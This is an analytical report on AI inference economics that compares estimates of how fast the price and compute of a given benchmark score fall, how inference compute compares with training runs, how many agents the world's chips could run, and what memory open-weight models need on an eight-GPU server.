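Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged for them. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then fitted this equation:

- log(price) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × years

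Here c is the yearly change in price for a constant score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on practice papers for AIME, a mathematics exam. It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, but that estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

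Epoch AI has since found a faster decline over a longer period. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the lowest price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold each year, on average, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, 725 times less. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, far above the average. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

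MIRI's estimate is higher still. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The cost of running the index fell by a median of 73-fold a year across score levels. An average that gives more weight to levels with more precise trends is 32,000-fold a year, mainly because o1, which was expensive per token and used many tokens, distorts the trend at one level. Without that level, the weighted average is 27-fold.

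At the other extreme, the September 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses posted prices for 3,208 models, estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell.

| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality, whole market | 2-fold |
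| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score, cheapest models | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost of a benchmark score, cheapest models | 13-fold |
| MIRI | Cost of a combined score, cheapest models | 27- to 73-fold |

Much of the difference comes from which models each estimate includes. The three higher estimates track the cheapest model at each level, as if users switched whenever something cheaper appeared, while Zhu tracks the market as a whole. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year among models that set a new record for score or price, but only 1.2-fold when the team included every model. The cheapest model is the better guide to what someone could do with a free choice of models, but the market average is closer to what customers pay.

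The estimated rate of decline also depends on the starting point. The first model to reach a score often does so inefficiently, and its developer can charge a high price. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Estimates based mostly on recent record scores will therefore overstate the usual rate of decline.

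Token counts or per-token prices alone can also mislead. In Denain's FrontierMath comparison for Epoch AI, o4-mini used nearly nine times as many output tokens as GPT-5.2 for about the same score. But each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. If the higher price reflects a larger model, compute also fell by much less than the number of tokens did. Denain estimates the general trend at very roughly a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

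### How much of the fall is compute?

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate the causes of the fall in prices. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The researchers divide the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices to get the part due to algorithms, and divide the trend for all models by the open-weight trend to get a rough measure of competition. The factors for hardware, algorithms and competition multiply to the total, apart from rounding.

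| Yearly fall in price due to | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The two totals differ by more than a factor of two, but the figures for algorithms are almost the same. This is the best available estimate of how fast the compute for a given score falls, though the 90% intervals are wide, running from about 1.5-fold to 7-fold for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4-fold to 8-fold for AIME. The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. It uses a 30% annual fall in costs, but the title of the cited source refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a smaller change. With that correction, the figure for algorithms would be about 3.5.

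The team also inferred the figure from prices, which is a more basic problem. "Algorithms" here means everything technical except hardware, such as better training data and distillation. In practice, it also includes anything else that lets a provider charge less for an open-weight model, such as fuller batches, and these other savings don't reduce the number of FLOP.

A more direct measurement suggests a slower decline. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied the energy efficiency of models that people run on their own machines. With hardware held constant, efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as similar to their own result, but it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

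Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines Gundlach and colleagues' figure with three estimates based on training and finds that the compute for a given ability falls about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Only Gundlach and colleagues' figure concerns inference, so the combined estimate doesn't independently confirm it. Tadepalli also notes that published rates differ by an order of magnitude.

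*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency in general at 2- to 6-fold a year. Neither range can be used for the compute needed to run a model, because developers often use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run.

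There is less evidence on agents, but it is roughly compatible with a threefold fall. In AISI's tests, newer models needed fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks. In the best case, a model needed about a quarter as many as one a year older. How much compute that saves depends on the models' sizes.

### Where the savings come from

Developers can make a model smaller without losing much ability by training it on more text. MIRI finds that models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The largest models can still grow in absolute terms, because their training budgets are growing.

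Distillation makes a small model more capable by training it on a stronger model's solutions. These include the stronger model's chains of thought, and the small model learns to predict them token by token. Because it is shown each step, it doesn't have to discover the method through trial and reward. The stronger model has to exist first, so distillation mainly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities.

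Models also learn to answer in fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at solving problems within the computation of a single token, which lets them skip some written steps. That may partly require larger models, though, which use more compute per token.

Reducing the compute used for attention and the size of caches, as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash does, helps agents most because their contexts are long. Tests with short questions, such as GPQA Diamond, capture little of this saving. The compute that agents need may therefore be falling faster than those tests suggest.

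Other software makes a machine faster without reducing the arithmetic. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so the chip fetches the large model's parameters from memory once for several tokens. Total FLOP rises slightly, but the text comes out sooner because memory speed usually limits how fast a model generates text.

Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the models. Each new generation of chips does more work per dollar, and companies undercut each other. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. Prices can rise for commercial reasons too. In July 2026, DeepSeek began charging 12 yuan per million output tokens instead of 6 for its V4 model during Beijing's working hours, according to *Зафиксирован слом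 модели ценообразования на рынке КНР* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The compute needed per token does not depend on the time of day.

### What helps someone who can't buy more machines?

A customer who rents computing power by the hour benefits from all of these changes, but someone with a fixed set of machines benefits only from better models and software.

| Change | Compute per task | Benefit on fixed hardware |
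|---|---|---|
| Smaller or distilled models | Falls | Yes, and they take up less memory |
| Fewer active parameters, same total | Falls | Yes, but they take up just as much memory |
| Shorter reasoning | Falls | Yes |
| Cheaper attention, smaller caches | Falls, mostly in long contexts | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | Rises slightly | Yes, through faster writing |
| Larger batches | Unchanged | Only when running many tasks at once |
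| Better chips | Unchanged | No |
| Thinner profit margins | Unchanged | No |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes better algorithms as equivalent in effect to more hardware. Suppose a task needs 100 servers for a week. If the compute required falls threefold a year, finishing the task in a week would take about 33 servers after one year and 11 after two. On only ten servers, the task would take ten weeks today and about eight days two years from now.

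The number of servers needed depends heavily on the rate. After two years, the task would need 42 servers at one end of the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond and 2 at the other. At the 1.8-fold rate implied by the energy measurements, it would need about 32. Applying Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall in price to hardware would produce a larger error. It would suggest that a single server could finish the task in about four days, which understates the hardware needed by a factor of 19 if the true rate for compute is threefold.

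The same arithmetic gives the time until a fixed set of machines can do a task at the required speed:

- years to wait = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute)

With a hundredth of the necessary computing power, the wait is 4.2 years at threefold a year.

This assumes that the better model fits into memory. Many recent savings come from models with few active parameters, which need less compute but not less memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that among open-weight models, these designs gave the best value at moderate and high cost levels, while models that use every parameter remained the cheapest for low scores. Some of the savings behind the threefold figure may therefore be unavailable on a machine with little memory.

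The owner also has to get the newer model. Better serving software can make the old model run faster, but shorter reasoning, smaller size and new forms of attention mostly come with new weights. If the best models stay closed, the owner has to wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, or train one.

### Do the savings carry over to real work?

All the main estimates rely on benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of small models. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a well-known test, and some questions leak into the training data. Denain notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. If so, a small model with the same score as an older, larger one is less capable overall, and part of the measured saving in compute comes from a loss of quality that the benchmark doesn't measure.

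Zhu measured how sensitive the estimated price trend is to contamination by leaving out benchmarks that showed signs of it. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated yearly change in price moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. A test can therefore rank models reliably and still be a poor basis for estimating a price trend, which also depends on how far apart the models are.

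According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the researchers who made Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate don't think training for the tests can explain the whole decline. This is plausible because the fall is so large. Even if such training made a model look ten times as efficient as it is, a 725-fold fall in price would still include a real fall of more than 70-fold. Training for the tests is a more serious problem for the estimate of a threefold yearly fall in compute, because a much smaller distortion would change the answer.

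Denain expects that a model below some number of parameters can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developer distils it. One possible reason, from research MIRI cites, is that the tasks that dominate the training data take up a small model's limited capacity. This leaves too little for rare and complex tasks, and more data doesn't help. MIRI's own comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day is consistent with this explanation. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the model with 117 billion parameters gained about five times as much per extra token as the one with 21 billion. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained at least as much per extra token as the larger one.

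Nobody knows how small a model can get while keeping a given ability, but shrinking models can't provide a threefold saving every year for long. If it were the only source of savings, the hypothetical model from earlier would go from 30 billion active parameters to about 370 million in four years. Reasoning can also only be shortened so far. Despite these limits, models that run on a single consumer graphics card have so far still matched the best models' benchmark scores within about a year, according to Epoch AI, though those scores may overstate small models' abilities.

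Meanwhile, the best models keep getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving the current record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. This can happen even while the price per token falls. In their example, if the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times more inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Part of the progress on GPQA Diamond depended on such spending, since scores improved only about half as fast at constant cost. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

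The pattern continued in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of writing to the cache by 75%. If compute rises with these costs, a fixed set of machines can do less work at the level of the newest models each year, even as it does last year's tasks faster.

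## How does running agents compare with training the model?

The compute that trained one leading model could produce about 2.5 trillion short chatbot answers, but only about 2.5 million agent runs of a billion tokens each. If each run does a week of human work, together they do about 48,000 years of full-time work. This result depends on the size of the training run, the size of the model, the number of tokens a week's work takes and the share of those tokens that comes from the cache. Changing any one of these can shift the result tenfold or more.

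### One task against one training run

According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer runs are probably larger, because the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a run that kept to this trend would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

Suppose the finished model has 100 billion active parameters. It then needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which gives these totals:

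- a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run equals 2.5 trillion of them
- a billion-token week of work takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the training run equals 2.5 million of them

AISI's round figure of a billion tokens for a week's work is probably too high, since its own data suggest roughly 80 to 250 million, but MirrorCode allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. As for model size, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. The table changes one assumption at a time.

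| Assumption changed | Person-years of work per training run |
|---|---|
| None | 48,000 |
| 50 billion active parameters | 96,000 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 16,000 |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 4,800 |
| 80 million tokens per week of work | 600,000 |
| 250 million tokens per week of work | 190,000 |
| 10 billion tokens per week of work | 4,800 |
| 95% of tokens come from the cache | 960,000 |
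| Training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 480,000 |

The table includes a trillion-parameter row because Grok 4 may have many more than 100 billion active parameters. By the rule for training compute, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to process 830 trillion tokens to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 55 times as many tokens as the hypothetical model from earlier. If half of that compute went into reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggested, and the other half into reading 40 trillion tokens of text, Grok 4 has about a trillion active parameters. However, a company can train a very large model and then serve customers a smaller one distilled from it, so the model customers use may still have close to 100 billion active parameters.

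If a typical week's work takes 250 million tokens, 95% of them from the cache, a training run uses as much compute as 3.8 million person-years of agent work for the 100-billion-parameter model and 380,000 for the trillion-parameter one. Attention over long contexts could reduce both figures by a factor of two or three in conventional designs. The figure of 48,000 is therefore probably too low, unless agents need far more tokens for a typical week's work than AISI's data suggest.

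### Earlier estimates on the same footing

Karnofsky's 2022 estimate of several hundred million copies running for a year looks thousands of times larger than 48,000 person-years. Most of the difference comes from Karnofsky's assumption of a 10³⁰ FLOP training run, which is 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. If each copy used 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed, Grok 4's training compute would run 160,000 copies for a year. Working at human speed for 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40, those copies would do about 670,000 person-years of work.

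On Karnofsky's numbers, a 40-hour week of human work takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A week of agent work that uses a billion tokens takes 14 times as much compute if the model processes every token in full, but 0.7 times as much if 95% of the tokens come from the cache. Although agents use many tokens, an hour of work they can do therefore takes about as much compute as Karnofsky assumed.

Dean (2025) did a similar calculation in *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Dean expected the leading company to finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2027. It would then use 6% of its chips to run 300,000 copies of a model equivalent to one with 10 trillion active parameters. Each copy would write 230 tokens per second, which Dean estimated as roughly 20 times human thinking speed. At that rate, a week of human work would take 1.7 million tokens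 and 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Today's agents use far more tokens for a week's work, but each token from Dean's model takes 100 times as much compute as one from a 100-billion-parameter model.

Dean calculated the figure of 300,000 copies from memory speed. By the usual rule, running that many copies takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about 3.5 times what Dean's assumed hardware, 400,000 H100-equivalents, can do at 16-bit precision. At 4-bit precision the chips would be just fast enough, but they would have to be busy about 86% of the time.

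The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. In another of Dean's examples, 1,000 specialised chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The faster copies each run 30 times as fast, but their combined output is a fifteenth as large. Dean also assumed 20,000 tokens of context per copy, which is short for an agent. But the same example allows about 1.25 MB of cache per token, 36 times as much as Kimi K2.6 needs, so a model that uses less cache per token could hold much longer contexts in the same memory.

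In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers GPT-5 was equivalent to, starting from tokens instead of copies. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, which would make it equal to 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two comparisons into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI can already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

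The median implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. If a week's work takes a billion tokens instead, or 200 million per working day, the same output equals only 95,000 workers. If 95% of those tokens come from the cache, it equals 1.9 million workers, well within Epoch AI's interval.

Greenblatt's much lower estimate is for a future system. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, he argues that AI may first match top human experts only by using a lot of inference compute on each task. He supposes that the leading company has $15 million worth of compute per hour and that this AI costs ten times as much as an expert paid $300 an hour. The company could then run the equivalent of 5,000 experts at once. Because AI can work about four times as many hours per week as a person, they would do the work of about 20,000 people.

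The table converts all four estimates to the compute needed for 40 hours of human work, then divides Grok 4's training compute by each result. For Epoch AI's estimate, it assumes 100 billion active parameters. For Greenblatt's, it assumes that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and that the model uses 10% of the chip's rated speed.

| Estimate | Assumed training run (FLOP) | FLOP per week of human work | Person-years from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
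|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 670,000 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 290,000 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | none | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 million |
| Greenblatt's scenario | none | 2 × 10²² | 450 |
| A billion tokens, no cache | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 48,000 |
| A billion tokens, 95% cached | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 960,000 |

Apart from Greenblatt's scenario and the uncached billion tokens, the estimates now differ by a factor of 12. Greenblatt's result is low because he assumed AI would cost ten times as much as a person. In METR's data, the best models' successful runs cost about 3% as much as a person. At that price, $15 million an hour would pay for the equivalent of 6.7 million people. But those runs were on software tasks that current models can do, while Greenblatt was writing about the first AI to beat top experts at nearly everything. Such a system could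 be very expensive at first even if routine work is already cheap.

Greenblatt didn't expect this scarcity to last. A year and a half after GPT-4, GPT-4o mini cost about 100 times less, a roughly 20-fold fall per year, though he chose the example because it was striking. If accelerated research raised the rate to 50-fold per year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million within a year. He told a reader that the scarcity might last three months or less.

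These are falls in price, whereas the compute needed for a given ability falls only about threefold a year. A leading company's own compute grows three- to fourfold a year. Together, these multiply the AI population by 9 to 12 a year, so growth from 20,000 to a million would take more than a year and a half unless AI speeds up its own development. Companies may also have little reason to run the most expensive systems because, as Greenblatt notes, they might get more from doing many tasks at a lower level of ability.

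A company that is still developing AI also can't use all of its chips to run copies of its model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* criticises the common assumption that a company will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same cluster. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, experiments take 35% of the leading company's compute and running the AI researchers takes only 6%, because adding more researchers would only make them wait longer for their experiments.

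### How developers divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, uses surprisingly little of the company's compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
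|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for use in training), and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute comes from one video model, and without its video models the company's share would be about 12%. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

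None of these figures include the compute used to serve users. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that inference took about 44% of OpenAI's total compute. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the remaining 56%, OpenAI was using about eight times as much compute to serve its models as to train the versions it released. This ratio is rough because it combines figures from different years.

Comparing FLOP directly gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips performed around 10²⁵ FLOP a day in late 2025. At that rate, they would match the FLOP of Grok 4's whole training run every 50 days. This somewhat overstates inference's compute use relative to training, because much of inference runs at lower numerical precision, where each operation requires less computing power.

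A forecast by the market research firm Gartner suggests that cloud customers are making the same shift. O'Reilly reports that Gartner expects organisations to spend $23 billion on inference and $19 billion on training in 2026, the first year in which inference spending is higher. The forecast covers only AI-optimised cloud infrastructure, a narrow part of the market. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year.

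Dean breaks the leading company's compute into more categories. The 2024 column is an estimate for OpenAI, and the other columns are forecasts made in April 2025.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Writing synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
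| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring other models | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this split a best guess, and it gives training runs a far larger share than Denain and Wu do. This is partly because Denain and Wu count only runs that led to released models, while Dean also includes attempts at the next generation. Dean's share for experiments in 2024 still looks much too low, since Denain and Wu found that most R&D spending went to work other than final runs.

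### Training that consists of running the model

Synthetic data, AI researchers, customers and monitoring all require running an existing model. In Dean's table, these uses account for 56% of compute in 2024 and 54% in 2026. Much of reinforcement learning is also inference, which adds to the share.

In reinforcement learning, the model must write many attempts at each task before it can learn from the graded results. By the usual rules, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes another 6, so if the model learns from every attempt, a quarter of the compute goes to inference. The share rises if the developer discards some attempts. Dean guesses that OpenAI kept about one token in 16 when it used GPT-4o to write synthetic data. If reinforcement learning kept the same fraction, inference would take 84% of the compute.

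Inference takes an even larger share of the chips' time than of the arithmetic, because chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. If they reach 10% of their rated speed during generation and 30% during training, the two take equal time even when the model is trained on every attempt. For this reason, Denain and Wu assume lower chip utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

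Longer tasks therefore increase the compute needed for training as well as for running agents. To learn from week-long projects, a model has to attempt them. At 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per attempt, a million attempts would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 40% of the compute that went into Grok 4, not counting the compute needed to learn from them. This also limits how far the gap between training and a single task can narrow, because a training run that includes a million week-long attempts must use at least a million times as much compute as one such task. The gap could narrow further only for tasks much longer than those in training.

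### How many agents could the world's chips run?

Epoch AI's newer estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), covers the whole world. Li and Bye start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They project memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, convert them into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

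Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at the same time on today's best models. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

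The 2025 estimate of 7 million workers covers one company's chips at the time, while this estimate of 140 million or more covers three years of worldwide chip production, including chips not yet made. The increase therefore does not represent a year's growth. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

The two estimates also define a worker differently. The 2025 estimate is meant to measure how much work the tokens do, whereas Li and Bye count each hour an agent runs as an hour of work. Their count can be too low when an agent does many hours of human work in one, as in the gotree run, and too high when an agent keeps repeating the same failed edit.

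Most of these chips will have other uses, and data centres may not be ready for all of them on time. Li and Bye also doubt that customers would pay for so many agents. If only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Either demand will have to grow even faster, or prices will fall, or many of the chips will be used for something else.

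In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, a pace that would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. Hardware capacity grows only a few-fold a year, so that pace can't continue for long. Token counts also exaggerate the growth in demand for compute. On OpenRouter, agents used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, but Tom's Hardware reports that cached tokens made up nearly all of their growth relative to human use.

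### Capacity for agents is growing faster than raw compute

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by the same quarter a year earlier. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw compute could support about 1.8 times as many agents.

Li's measure estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request in the calculation has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Serving these requests depends heavily on how much memory a chip has, how quickly it reads that memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip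 can do as much as eight older H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic speed.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, made up about 73% of the world's capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak compute. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth is narrow, from 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about which chips companies bought and how many. Real software may run slower than calculated. In a check with Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved only about half the calculated throughput. The growth rate would still hold if older chips fall short by a similar proportion.

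Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. Moving from Nvidia's GB300 to its next chip, the VR200, should raise capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the raw computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

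The AI 2027 forecast assumed that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. The number of agents the world's chips can run may therefore rise quickly even if the models stop becoming more efficient.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between the compute used to train a model and the compute used for a single request has narrowed about a millionfold, or about 50,000-fold if 95% of the agent's tokens come from the cache. But this compares an answer that takes a chatbot seconds with a project that takes a person a week. Most of the extra compute goes to extra work, so we can infer little from the narrower gap about how much labour a trained model can supply.

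The gap between the compute used to train a model and the compute needed to run one on a fixed kind of work is widening. The compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, while the largest training runs grow about fivefold. On those trends, the hours of the same work that could be run with the newest training run's compute grow about 15-fold each year. Even if training runs grew more slowly, the gap would still widen as long as models became more efficient to run.

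The compute for the longest task that agents can do may grow as fast as training compute, or faster, if agents use a constant amount of compute per hour the task would take a human. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. If the length of the longest task doubles every four months, as METR's David Rein guesses, it grows eightfold a year, and the gap narrows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. But if the length doubles every five months, it also grows about fivefold a year, and the gap hardly changes. At either rate, a single task would still use far less compute than a training run in the near future.

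Across a whole company, running models already uses more compute than the final training run. For a developer with hundreds of millions of users, inference is no longer a small addition to training, and reinforcement learning makes the two hard to separate. Inference's lead may not keep growing, though. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is rising about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will take up a growing share of these companies' chips unless hardware improvements make up the difference.

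## What could a capable agent do on one server or a small cluster?

A server with eight H100 chips can run several of the best open-weight models, though the largest ones don't fit. The agents on it could probably do the work of a few dozen people, with a plausible range of about 3 to 300.

### How much memory do the weights need?

Kimi K3 is one of the leading open-weight models of 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, a profile by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips. The weights take up 2.8 TB at 8 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so holding the weights alone requires 35 chips (five eight-chip servers) at 8 bits or 18 chips (three servers) at 4 bits.

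Smaller models need much less. The chip counts in the table cover only the weights and leave little or no room for caches.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits | H100s at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 2,800 GB | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 | 1,600 GB | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
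| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 | 744 GB | 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | 432 billion | 216 GB | 3 | 432 GB | 6 |

One server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, which can hold the last three models at 4 bits but only MiniMax M3 at 8 bits.

Real weights are somewhat larger than these figures. Kimi K3's 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.5 TB, and its developer, Moonshot AI, keeps attention and a few other parts at higher precision, which takes more memory. A server with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, has about 1.5 TB of memory, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 doesn't fit on such a server. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but that is advice for serving many users efficiently.

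The 4-bit column also assumes that the model still works well at 4 bits. Moonshot prepared Kimi K3 for this by using 4-bit weights in the later stages of training. Compressing an 8-bit model to 4 bits after training may make it less capable.

An owner can get around the memory limit by keeping the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but much slower. Kimi K3 uses about 52 GB of parameters per token at 4 bits, so a processor that reads 500 GB per second from ordinary memory could generate no more than about 10 tokens per second. It would also be slow to process new text, which takes a lot of arithmetic.

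### Room for the agents' histories

The memory left over after loading the weights limits how many agents can work at once. With Kimi K2.6 loaded at 4 bits, eight H100s have about 140 GB left. The model's cache takes 35 KB per token, which leaves room for about 4 million tokens of history across all agents.

AgentX, a benchmark by Quilici and colleagues, shows how much history agents carry as they work. It replays 393 recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, including pauses and short-lived helper agents. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro tests, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

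SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that a server with eight B300s kept about 43 million tokens in its fast cache while serving 384 sessions, or about 112,000 tokens per session. At that length, the H100 server running Kimi K2.6 has room for about 35 agents. If Kimi K2.6 used as much cache per token as DeepSeek's first model, the server would have room for only three.

Extra memory is especially valuable because the weights take up the same space on any machine, which leaves the added space for history. A B300 has 50% more memory than a B200, but the B300 server kept almost twice as much history, 43 million tokens versus 22 million. With 196 sessions, the B200 server read 73% of the text it needed from fast memory and nearly 20% from ordinary memory, and reprocessed the rest.

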